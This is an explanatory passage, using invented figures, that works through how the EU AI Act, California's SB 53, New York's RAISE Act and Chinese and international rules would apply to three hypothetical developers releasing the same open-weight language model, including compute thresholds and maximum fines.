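Suppose, with invented figures, that a Chinese company, an American start-up and an American university each release the same open-weight language model in December 2026. The model uses 60 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, so training took about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. Each developer uses a free licence and lets people in Europe download the weights. The company has an annual turnover of €300 million and runs a chatbot in China, the start-up earns €4 million, and the university sells nothing.

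| Rule | Chinese company | American start-up | American university |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Must evaluate the model | Must evaluate the model | Must evaluate the model |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Training below the threshold | Training below the threshold | Training below the threshold |
| US voluntary review | Outside it: foreign and open | Reportedly exempt | Reportedly exempt |
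| China's Interim Measures | Cover the chatbot, mainly its content | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| Seoul commitments | Only if it signed | Only if it signed | Not a signatory |

The university cannot rely on the AI Act's research exception, which covers models only before they reach the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. All three developers therefore face the €15 million maximum, since 3% of the Chinese company's turnover is only €9 million. A €15 million fine would equal almost four years' income for the start-up, although the Commission has to keep any fine proportionate. All three can try to convince the Commission that the model poses no systemic risk.

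If the model had taken ten times as much training, it would have exceeded the American thresholds too, but none of the three developers earns enough to fall under the main duties in California or New York. If the developers had instead stopped at 20 trillion tokens, training would have taken 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The model would probably have been only slightly weaker, and none of them would have had a legal duty to test it for biological misuse unless the Commission designated it.
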